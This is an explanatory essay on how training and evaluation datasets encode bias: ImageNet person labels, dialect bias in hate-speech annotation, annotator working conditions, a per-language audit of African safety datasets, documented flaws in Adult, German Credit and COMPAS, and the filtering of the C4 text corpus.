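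Luccioni and Crawford call the underlying mistake "automated essentialism", the belief that a person has a fixed identity which a machine can identify from an image. They ask why a woman holding a child must be a "mother", or what makes someone a "stranger", and to whom. They would object to any set of categories meant to say who somebody is.

ImageNet's makers concede much of this. They write that calling a label "safe" does not mean that it is possible, useful or ethical to infer it from a picture, and they wonder whether "basketball player" should become a person interacting with a basketball. That change would meet most of the objection, because the new label would describe what is in the picture without making a claim about the person's identity. The critics' case is strong for labels of character, kinship and religion, but weak for labels of visible activities, such as "swimmer", which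 a program needs in order to spot swimmers in trouble.

If the objection covers all classification by appearance, it would also rule out audits such as *Gender Shades*, which classify people this way. Researchers can avoid guessing by asking people to describe themselves, as Sony did for its benchmark, but only when they can reach those people. Removing categories from ImageNet does not change the fact that nobody asked the people in it for anything.

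### Older copies and the effect on models

The old version of ImageNet stayed in use for years, as did withdrawn face datasets. Luccioni and Crawford checked which version of ImageNet developers had used to train 65 models in a popular public library.

| Version | Models |
|---|---|
| Original release of 2011 | 24 |
| Google's copy of that release | 32 |
| Microsoft's copy of that release | 6 |
| Reduced version without the smallest categories | 2 |
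| Repaired version of 2021 | 1 |

The figure of one in 65 understates how widely the repaired version was adopted, because most of these models date from 2021 or earlier. Of the 20 that Luccioni and Crawford count as trained since the repair, one used the repaired version. That is still very low, even though the official site no longer offers the 2011 release. Companies had their own copies of it, and anyone else could find the files on sharing sites. The survey covers only public models, so it doesn't show what commercial systems use.

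The repair also left untouched the 1,000 competition categories, which are what most researchers mean by "ImageNet". Only three of them describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in many pictures in the other categories. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane report that this subset includes pornographic pictures, and others taken up women's skirts or on beaches without consent. They suggest replacing such pictures with new ones of paid volunteers, but worry that the volunteers would mostly be people who needed the money. ImageNet's makers later released a version of the subset with blurred faces, and found that models trained on it were only slightly less accurate.

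Some of the best evidence of harm, including the poorer results on pictures from Pakistan and India, concerns this subset. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained on the subset made errors that matched racial stereotypes. Removing the label "loser" from the full collection cannot have changed those results.

The repair could matter more for models trained on the full collection. Developers usually train such a model further on their own data and replace ImageNet's categories with their own, so the insults disappear from its answers. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Luccioni argues that the associations behind the insults can survive and affect later uses such as predictive policing. This is plausible, but the essay contains no measurements, and Yang and colleagues did not test it. Testing it would require training the same model on the 2011 and 2021 versions, adapting both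 to the same task and comparing their errors for each group.

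## Who labels offensive speech

Moderation software learns what counts as offensive from posts that people have labelled. As with ImageNet's photographs, several paid workers usually judge each post, and the majority answer becomes the label. This works well for pictures of cats, because most disagreements are mistakes. But people may disagree about whether a post is offensive because they speak different dialects or hold different views, and majority voting treats those disagreements as mistakes too.

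### How a vote erases a minority

Suppose a forum asks five people to label 100 posts. Only one of the five speaks a local dialect. Thirty of the posts are friendly greetings in that dialect, and they contain a word that outsiders take for an insult.

| Posts | Four outsiders | Dialect speaker | Label after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insults | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| 50 harmless posts | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
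| 30 dialect greetings | Offensive | Not offensive | Offensive |

The finished dataset has 50 posts labelled "offensive", and a developer who sees only the labels cannot tell that one annotator objected to 30 of them. A program trained on this data would learn to flag the greeting.

Adding annotators from the same pool makes this worse. Suppose a fifth of the pool speaks the dialect and the forum draws annotators at random for each post. Dialect speakers would be in the majority for about 6% of the greetings with five annotators per post, but for fewer than one in 2,000 with 25. Extra votes cancel out random mistakes, but they also make the larger group more likely to decide the label.

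An overall agreement figure would be of little use for detecting mistakes that survive the vote. Pairs of annotators agree 88% of the time on average. The figure would be the same if each of the five had mislabeled six posts that the others labeled correctly, but then the vote would have corrected every mistake.

### Computing Cohen's kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people give the same items the same labels. The raw percentage can flatter a dataset, because people sometimes agree by luck. Two annotators who each call 95% of posts harmless, choosing at random, would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

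κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On the forum, each outsider marks 50 of the 100 posts offensive and the dialect speaker marks 20, and they agree on 70. If they had used the labels equally often but at random, both would say "offensive" for 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of posts and "not offensive" for 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%:

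κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa is 1 between any two outsiders. Comparing pairs shows who disagrees with whom, but is possible only if the dataset's makers keep every annotator's answers.

### African American English and the label "offensive"

African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them speak it and some other people do. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxic language, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

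"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" looks for the source of toxicity scores in two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. An existing program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. On a scale from −1 to 1, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Its correlation with the most serious label, hate speech, was much weaker, at −0.06 in the smaller collection and 0.14 in the larger.

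These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The creators of the smaller collection found tweets by searching for words from a hate speech database, and such a search may also pick up slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and acknowledged that they had not tested this.

They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on AAE tweets with its errors on "white-aligned" tweets, whose vocabulary is more typical of white Americans.

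| Result on test tweets | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Smaller collection: inoffensive tweets called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger collection: non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on AAE, yet it flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive. Annotators had called most of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier could score well by labeling almost all of them offensive. The 46.3% may be too low because it was calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If they wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that did the same was counted as correct.

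The pattern held in a separate collection of tweets, where the same classifiers flagged AAE at more than twice the rate of white-aligned English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites similar results from Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found the bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

Developers can reduce the problem without new labels. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to ignore signs of dialect. It wrongly flagged far fewer AAE tweets and detected hate speech almost as well.

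### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues also tried to change how workers labelled tweets. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the text with instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the workers' answers for AAE tweets.

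| What workers had to go on | "Could offend someone": yes | "Could offend someone": no | "Offensive to me": yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

The remaining workers answered "maybe". Telling workers about a tweet's dialect reduced the number of "yes" answers about whether it could offend someone by more than a fifth. The effect on whether workers were offended themselves was small enough to be due to chance, but the effect of telling them about race was statistically significant.

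This is good evidence that the wording of a task changes the labels, but it doesn't show which labels were right. Workers may have said "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced, and some might have excused an abusive tweet. Three-quarters of them were white. Sap and colleagues did not report training a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on moderation is unknown.

The experiment also shows how much kappa can differ from raw agreement. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally, but the kappas were 0.48 and 0.30. By the formula, chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement on the first question and 63% on the second.

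### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined which annotators give which labels. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five in African American English (AAE), five anti-Black and five vulgar. They then asked the raters about their politics and beliefs, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists.

People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. They were only slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English (AAE) racist (a correlation of 0.09), and not significantly more likely to call them offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives found AAE both more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The paper's summary presents the findings on anti-Black posts and AAE together, although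 the evidence for the first is much stronger.

Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English (AAE). Balancing annotators by race might therefore do little to improve these labels. However, only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black, and race is an imperfect proxy for knowing the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak AAE or who understand that its typical words are not toxic in themselves.

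They call majority votes inadequate for this kind of task and want datasheets to report annotators' attitudes. This would help readers, but it would not settle whose attitudes should count. Some makers of hate speech datasets have deliberately hired liberal crowd workers, a choice that affects which speech gets labeled hateful as well as the quality of the labels.

### DICES keeps the disagreement

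*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset that keeps individual ratings. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy breaches. Most such datasets have three to five raters per conversation. In the main part of DICES, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, and the answers of 104 were kept.

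The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from 12 combinations of age and race, but nearly half of the final 104 were in the youngest of the three age groups. They describe differences between raters as diversity rather than bias. Because everyone rated the same conversations, a difference between two groups cannot come from one group having seen worse material. Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, but white raters did by two others, so which group appears more consistent depends on the measure used.

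A second part of DICES has 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India. The raters sometimes had little context. *SimBench* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the data, gives the example of a conversation in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason.

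Keeping the votes does not remove the need for judgement. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. This was sensible, but it could also have excluded someone who sincerely found every reply safe. The 12 groups are also small, averaging fewer than ten people each. And if most of one group call a reply unsafe and most of another do not, a developer still has to decide whether the chatbot may say it.

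Machine-readable records can also include annotators' demographics. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses DICES to demonstrate an extension of Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning datasets. The extension has a field for this information.

### The clients who write the instructions

All of this research explains labels by looking at the people who assigned them. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that this focus hides the power of the clients who order the work. In their view, research on "worker bias" assumes that every item has a true label, that workers are free to depart from it, and that their judgement makes data worse. In practice, clients choose the categories and write the instructions, and crowd workers who ignore them risk a ban from the platform.

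Earlier fieldwork supports the point about freedom. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) reports that image annotators who were unsure of a label asked themselves what the client would want rather than what the data contained. Few could risk their income by objecting. Miceli and colleagues interviewed workers in Argentina who earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour, and a retired woman in Venezuela whose monthly pension was worth $1.

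Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as not "real" and cancelled their accounts. More Indigenous names in the training data might have reduced the errors, but the questions of who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all would have remained.

Their criticism also applies to datasheets, which distinguish a dataset's creators from its consumers. A company that orders labels to its own specification would count as a consumer, even though it made most of the important decisions. A datasheet may also list the racial categories in a dataset without saying how annotators decided who belonged in each.

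The paper is a commentary and doesn't measure any of this, but the dialect experiment is good evidence for its argument. Sap and colleagues changed only the information workers received, and the labels changed. The later study of beliefs suggests that workers matter too, since people given the same instructions rated posts very differently. But the researchers deliberately asked for personal opinions. Annotators' views probably matter most where the client leaves the definition open, and the client decides how open it is. The client also decides whom to hire and how to combine their answers, so even workers' own biases reach the model through the client's choices.

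### Documentation made with data workers

If clients shape the labels, documentation should cover the relationship between clients and workers. For *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) spent two and a half years designing such documentation with two companies that label data for clients. They held 33 interviews and five workshops. One company, in Buenos Aires, hired people from poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, began by hiring refugees and later passed most of its work to a partner organisation in Syria.

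Both companies already kept records, but not mainly for workers. In 2019 the Argentine company mostly documented errors, which it showed on a scoreboard that all staff could see. It later built a wiki about its projects, but many workers could not open the full version because clients wanted confidentiality. The Bulgarian company wrote its forms in English, which most of the Syrian workers could not read.

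In one workshop, three university researchers who had ordered labels for harbour surveillance videos tried to guess what annotators needed to know. They came up with the categories, difficult cases and how precise the labels had to be. The annotators added what the researchers had missed, which was how much the work paid and whether the data could harm anyone. They were concerned both for the people in the videos and for annotators, who sometimes have to look at violent material.

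Workers at the two companies wanted to know who the client was, what product it was building and where the data came from. They also wanted a history of changes to the instructions and a way to send comments back to the client. The Syrian workers, whose pay depended on the project, asked for a difficulty rating and clear information about wages. Several of these requests could improve the labels as well as the job. For example, an annotator who knows what a system is for can point out a category that will not work, though this helps only if someone pays attention to the comment.

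The study was also subject to the limits it describes. The Argentine company refused to invite a client or to hold a session without managers. The Syrian workers did get their own session, and they used it largely to discuss pay, because managers split each project's fee equally regardless of how much work each person had done, a problem that a better documentation form cannot fix. Miceli and colleagues did not test whether their proposals led to more accurate labels or fairer models. In a later project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers do the research themselves and are paid for two to four months of it.

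*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a set of questions for dataset developers about how they defined the task, selected annotators, chose a platform and handled disagreement. These questions fill the standard datasheet's gap on annotators. But the developer writes the answers, so a worker who thought the instructions were wrong would still depend on the developer to report the objection.

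### Auditing one language at a time

Many groups of annotators label a multilingual dataset, and good work by one group is little evidence of good work by the others. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, the August 2026 audit that drew attention to the unreliable Kenyan labels, therefore examined each language separately. It covers 20 datasets for detecting harmful text or testing chatbots, divided into 25 "slices" that each contain one language from one resource: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

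An auditor filled in 31 fields for every slice, starting from the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The fields cover how the text was produced, who labelled it, how far the annotators agreed, which harms it includes and whether anyone can download it. Separate fields record whether native speakers wrote the text and whether they reviewed it, because either can happen without the other. The auditors compared each description with the paper's methods section and, where possible, with the released files.

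TukaBench is a set of prompts for getting chatbots to break their rules. Its makers first wrote the African-language prompts in English, then translated them by machine before native speakers edited them, but descriptions of the dataset implied that native speakers had composed them. The released Hausa file had 300 prompts, although the paper described 986.

Another dataset, UbuntuGuard, put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation process, and a single native speaker of each language checked 20 samples. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 for translation quality, but the Hausa ones scored only 66.4. The makers released the Hausa documents even though their own threshold was 70.

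Only six of the 25 slices came with a figure for agreement between annotators in that language:

| Language | Dataset | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | AfriHate | 0.75 |
| Hausa | AfriSenti | 0.66 |
| Swahili | AfriHate | 0.55 |
| Swahili | A set of political hate speech | 0.44, later 0.55 |
| Swahili | XTREMESPEECH, Kenyan part | 0.13 |
| French | PolyGuard | 0.47 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. PolyGuard used a different measure, and both Hausa figures are "free-marginal" kappas, which assume that annotators guessing at random would choose each label equally often. This assumption can change the result considerably when one label is rare. For example, if two annotators each mark 10 of 100 posts offensive but only five of those are the same posts, they agree on 90 posts. Cohen's kappa is then 0.44, while the free-marginal version is 0.80.

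Dataset makers sometimes leave out agreement figures deliberately. Measuring agreement requires several people to read the same abusive text, and the makers of one Hausa dataset avoided this to protect their annotators. The auditors accept that reason but want dataset makers to state it.

XTREMESPEECH had seemed a model of good practice. Its makers recruited local fact-checkers, published a full data statement and discussed the low Kenyan figure. The fact-checkers sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. The auditors blame these categories, which were designed for comparing countries, rather than the people applying them. This explanation would fit the argument about clients and instructions, but it is not proven. AfriHate used the same categories for Hausa and Swahili, and agreement was still lower in Swahili than in Hausa.

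Documentation of a whole collection can mislead readers about one part even if every statement in it is true. An average can hide a weak part. If 9,000 passages from three countries had a kappa of 0.60 and 1,000 from a fourth had 0.13, the average weighted by size would still be 0.55. A general description, such as "native speakers reviewed the text", may be accurate for most languages but not for one added later. Problems also tend to coincide, which a reader checking one claim at a time could easily miss. The Hausa slices, for example, covered the fewest kinds of harm and were also the most likely to be unreleased or unlicensed.

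The audit is itself weakened by having only one person judge each slice, and the team did not measure how often a second auditor would have agreed. The team published its reasons for each judgement, so others can check them. Its main recommendation is a table with one row per language, giving the size, origin and agreement figure for each, or the reason there is no figure.

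## Flaws found in the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets

Many researchers who develop methods for making models fairer have tested them on the same three datasets. Adult contains answers to a US census survey from 1994, German Credit contains records of loans from a German bank in the 1970s, and COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Florida.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, by Alessandro Fabris, Stefano Messina and colleagues, surveys 558 papers on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Over 100 other datasets appeared only once.

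### How three tables became the standard

Testing for fairness between groups requires a column for the group, such as sex or race, and a label that is favourable more often for one group than for another. The three datasets had both and were free to download. German Credit and Adult appeared in two of the first papers on the subject, from 2008 and 2009. COMPAS came from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that drew wide attention to biased algorithms. Later researchers used the same datasets to compare their results with earlier ones and to show that they had not made up data to suit their method.

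Adult, German Credit and COMPAS are popular but poorly documented. Fabris and colleagues say the field has a "documentation debt", partly because some facts were never recorded and partly because others did not reach the people who needed them. They wrote a datasheet and a nutrition label for each of the three. Doing this for every dataset would have taken too long, so they also designed the data brief, a short entry on a dataset's purpose, features, sensitive attributes, labelling and prediction task. They wrote 226 briefs, with comments from 79 people who had made the datasets or knew them well.

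Documentation written decades later has gaps that nobody can fill. The datasheets for COMPAS and German Credit list ethical review as "unknown", and the exact definition of one of Adult's columns is lost.

### Adult and the $50,000 threshold

The label in the Adult dataset records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data is good by the standards of machine learning, since trained interviewers collected it from a carefully drawn sample, and people reported their own sex and race. But predicting income from this data has little practical use, and the $50,000 threshold is arbitrary.

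*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed how much Adult's $50,000 income threshold matters. In 1994 the median American income was $26,000. Only about 24% of people earned more than $50,000, including about 12% of Black people and 11% of women. A standard model trained on Adult classified 85% of people correctly overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. The higher accuracy for these groups is weak evidence that the model served them better, because a program that answered "no" for every woman would be correct for about 89% of them and still miss every woman who earned more than $50,000.

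Ding and colleagues needed people's actual incomes to try other thresholds, but Adult recorded only whether each income was above a single threshold. The documentation named the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several surveys, so they had to find the right one and match Adult's columns against more than 400 candidate variables. A sentence about provenance in 1996 would have saved them most of this work. The resulting table includes incomes and covers 49,531 people, slightly more than Adult's 48,842.

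They then varied the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000 and applied three methods for reducing unfairness. One goal was demographic parity, which means the same share of each group gets a "yes". Achieving it reduced accuracy far more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

A simple calculation shows why the cost depends on the threshold. In the version of Adult used by Ceccon and colleagues, 31.3% of men and 11.4% of women earn more than $50,000, and women make up 32% of the table. Even a program that knew everyone's income would have to give a wrong "yes" to another 19.9% of women to achieve parity:

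0.32 × 19.9% = 6.4% of all answers wrong

Changing the income threshold changes both the real difference between men and women and the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness. A researcher who tested only at $50,000 could honestly report that the loss was small, and be wrong about most other thresholds.

### What Adult's replacement changed

Ding and colleagues released folktables, a software package that draws on a larger census survey, sent to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires them to answer. Besides income, users can predict employment, public health insurance, moving house and long commutes. Each task covers every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The main income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult directly, but users can choose other thresholds.

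Separate data for each state let researchers check whether a result from one state held in others. One method achieves demographic parity by setting a different cutoff for each group after training. It reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. A model adjusted to be fair in one state could be unfair in another. Results varied less over time. A model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap between groups barely changed.

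More data did not close the gap between how often models identified white and Black high earners. A model trained on the 1994 data identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. With data on about 1.6 million people from 2018, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues explain that better data can eventually remove nearly all errors in recognising faces, but that nobody can work out a person's income exactly from age, job and education. A model that predicts income will therefore always be wrong about some people, and its designers influence which people those are.

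The comparison between the two years is rough. About 37% of people in the new table earn more than $50,000, compared with about a quarter in the old one, so the two models' prediction tasks differ. The new data also covers only the United States.

### German Credit and the sex variable

German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and the label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. The dataset excludes applicants the bank refused. Bad loans make up 30% of the table because they were deliberately oversampled.

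One column in the German Credit dataset combines sex and marital status. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) contains the original explanation of the column's codes. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the data back through German sources and found that this explanation was wrong. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) gives the corrected version.

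| Code | Original meaning | Corrected meaning | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated | 50 |
| 2 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman who is not single, or single man | 310 |
| 3 | Man, single | Man, married or widowed | 548 |
| 4 | Man, married or widowed | Woman, single | 92 |

The original codes give a count of 310 women and 690 men, but both groups are mixed. The 690 include the only borrowers who were certainly women, the 92 with code 4, and the 310 include an unknown number of single men. Nobody can separate these men from the women in their group, because the bank's data gave both the same code. A fairness score for sex on this table therefore compares two mixed groups, and a method that narrows the gap between them could widen the gap between actual men and women.

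The original codes also reversed the column for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. Such mistakes matter when someone interprets the results, but they don't affect a program, which uses only the codes. This is probably why they lasted 25 years.

The correction reached few of the people who needed it. The repository's original page still shows the old codes without a warning, as does a library record from December 2024, Dua and Graff's *German credit risk dataset*. Fabris and colleagues list papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex as the sensitive attribute. MaRDI's *German Credit Risk* describes a copy that lists each borrower as male or female, so a user of that copy cannot tell that there was a combined code. Some maintainers did act, and R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}* describes a version that includes the correction. As with withdrawn face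 datasets, a notice on the page people visit would have been useful and taken little effort.

### COMPAS and the difference between arrest and crime

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. To check it for racial bias, ProPublica's journalists combined its scores with court, jail and prison records from Broward County, Florida. Their main table contains two years of follow-up data on 7,214 defendants scored in 2013 or 2014.

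ProPublica built the COMPAS dataset by matching people to criminal records, and about 4% of the matches were wrong. The records ended in April 2016, so they could not show that anyone scored after April 2014 had gone two years without an arrest. ProPublica kept only the people from this later group who had been rearrested, so all of them count as reoffenders. The table also includes names and dates of birth, and the defendants probably never agreed to its publication.

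Even if every record were correct, the label would still be only a proxy for whether someone committed a new offence, because it shows whether the authorities booked them into jail for one.

Suppose the table has 1,000 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each reoffend. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and rearrest 320 of its 400 reoffenders, but only 160 of the 400 in the second. A program that predicts rearrest perfectly makes no mistakes by the table's labels, so any comparison of error rates will show it to be fair. Yet it rates 32% of defendants from the first neighbourhood as high risk and 16% from the second, although both groups reoffend equally often.

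Another program predicts reoffending perfectly and rates 600 people in each neighbourhood as low risk. According to the labels, 680 people in the first neighbourhood and 840 in the second should have been rated low risk, because they were not rearrested. The program's true positive rate would be 600/680, or 88%, in the first neighbourhood and 600/840, or 71%, in the second. In the table, the program would look unfair by 17 percentage points even though it treats people equally.

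These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the effect is in Broward County, because there is no record of the crimes police missed. Fabris and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can be fair on COMPAS data without being fair in reality. They cite Bao and colleagues' advice against using the dataset to demonstrate new methods at all, since misleading results could influence the debate about criminal justice.

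It is easy to forget the difference between rearrest and reoffending. Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues describe the COMPAS label as showing whether someone "re-offended". The nutrition label in the preprint of the 2022 survey lists the meaning of the column they used as "unknown".

### What group counts leave out

Ceccon and colleagues ran their experiments with removed groups and flipped labels on German Credit by age, Adult by marital status, and a dataset on violent crime in American communities, in addition to COMPAS and Adult by gender. The figures below are again gaps in true positive rates.

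| Dataset and groups | No damage | Group removed entirely | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (over 25, 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Adult (married, not married) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Communities and Crime (white, other) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Removing the disadvantaged group slightly reduced the gap in all three cases, while flipping all its favourable labels greatly increased it. The German Credit figures are imprecise because each test used only 100 borrowers. About 19 of them were young, and about 11 of those paid on time. One different prediction among those 11 would change the true positive rate for young borrowers by about nine percentage points.

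Documentation that records only group counts cannot reveal label bias, because changing someone's label does not change which group they belong to. Adult is 48% married people and 52% unmarried people. Flipping every favourable label for unmarried people leaves those percentages unchanged but raises the gap in the resulting models from 0.36 to 0.63. Group counts can also be wrong, as German Credit shows.

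As a supplement, Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile with three measurements:

- the difference between the groups' shares of the dataset;
- how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases when the advantaged group is involved, which may indicate label bias;
- the strength of the proxies.

In most tests, each measurement responded to its own kind of bias and hardly to the others. The profile also helped predict whether a repair would work. Removing the strongest proxy for marital status made models trained on Adult much fairer, but removing the strongest proxy for race made little difference in folktables, where the proxies were weak.

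The label measurement is the least reliable of the three. It barely changed when the researchers flipped labels in COMPAS, and it cannot distinguish biased labels from a real difference between groups. None of the three measurements has an agreed threshold for concern. A high value is a reason to find out how people produced the labels, which only a written account can explain.

Counts are still worth recording, because a developer with only 11 suitable people in the test data needs to know that before trusting the result. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest saving scarce data about disadvantaged groups for testing.

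### FairGround's test of seven methods

If results depend so much on the data, a method that works on three datasets may fail on others. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets for testing this. It includes notes on each dataset's origin, sensitive attributes and label, and software that prepares all the datasets in the same way.

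They combined the tables with different choices of sensitive attribute to make 136 scenarios. On each one they tried seven methods for reducing unfairness and an ordinary model for comparison, using five random divisions of the data, which gave 5,440 models. Many of the methods changed the results by 0.01 or less. Larger improvements in fairness often came with lower accuracy. Three methods tended to rank well, but no method was consistently best, and one of the three sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

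Simson and colleagues also checked which methods ever came first at reducing the gap in true positive rates. All seven did so somewhere in the full collection of 44 tables, but only four did on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. A researcher who used only those three tables might dismiss three methods that work best elsewhere. Part of this difference arises because 44 tables give methods more chances to come first than three do. But six methods came first at least once on just five tables chosen from FairGround for their variety. Six also did on five tables from an existing toolkit, so adding a couple of tables may help nearly as much as choosing them carefully.

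Proxy strength was among the most useful facts for predicting how much each of the seven methods would help. This agrees with the experiments on label bias, although Fabris worked on both studies. The finding also gives dataset makers a practical reason to document proxy strength, since developers could use it to choose a method.

The 44 tables in the collection come from only about 22 separate sources and include ten versions of folktables, four of German Credit and three of COMPAS. Nearly 60% of the tables are from the United States. Simson and colleagues did not repeat particular published studies, so their results give reason to doubt general claims based on a few tables but do not show which of those claims are false.

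### Whether researchers still use the old tables

The three datasets were still in common use in 2025. Simson and colleagues write that studies commonly focus on a narrow set of datasets and give these three as examples. Ceccon and colleagues used all three that year, though for German Credit they used the corrected version and compared borrowers by age.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives one reason researchers still use these datasets. It acknowledges their problems but describes them as a de facto benchmark that had to be included, and it adds three tasks from Adult's replacement. This is a reasonable compromise for one study because readers can compare the old results with the new. But if every study does the same, the old datasets will remain the standard. It is unclear whether their share of fairness research has fallen since the 2021 count.

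## What filtering removed from the C4 text corpus

Language models first learn general patterns from a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, before developers adapt them to particular tasks. Nobody labels this text, so the main decisions are what to collect and what to throw away. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, and Google used it to train its T5 model. They published their filtering rules, and other researchers later worked out whose writing the rules had removed.

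### How the filters work

The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that produces about 20 terabytes of text a month. Most of this is menus, error messages and repeated material. Raffel and colleagues took the text for April 2019 and applied these rules:

- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
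- Drop any page with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop any page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", a public blocklist.
- Drop any line containing "Javascript", and any page containing a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
- If the same three sentences in a row appear more than once, keep one copy.
- Drop any page unless a program called langdetect is at least 99% sure that it is in English.

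*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) published C4 in three versions so that anyone could see what the filters had removed.

| Version | Pages | Tokens (roughly, words) |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Finished C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text. The pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it left, probably because a longer page has more chances to include a listed word. The list was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, where blocking a word does little harm. In C4, a single use of "sex" removes the whole page.

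### Where the pages came from

Google's patent site supplied more of C4's text than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, which means many of them were probably machine translations. Wikipedia and news sites were also among the largest sources.

Dodge and colleagues estimated the pages' countries of origin by looking up where 175,000 of them were hosted. The United States hosted 51.3% of these. For every 100 pages hosted in the United States, there were 3.4 hosted in India, 0.1 in the Philippines, 0.06 in Pakistan and 0.03 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The true imbalance may be smaller, because a Nigerian newspaper can use an American server.

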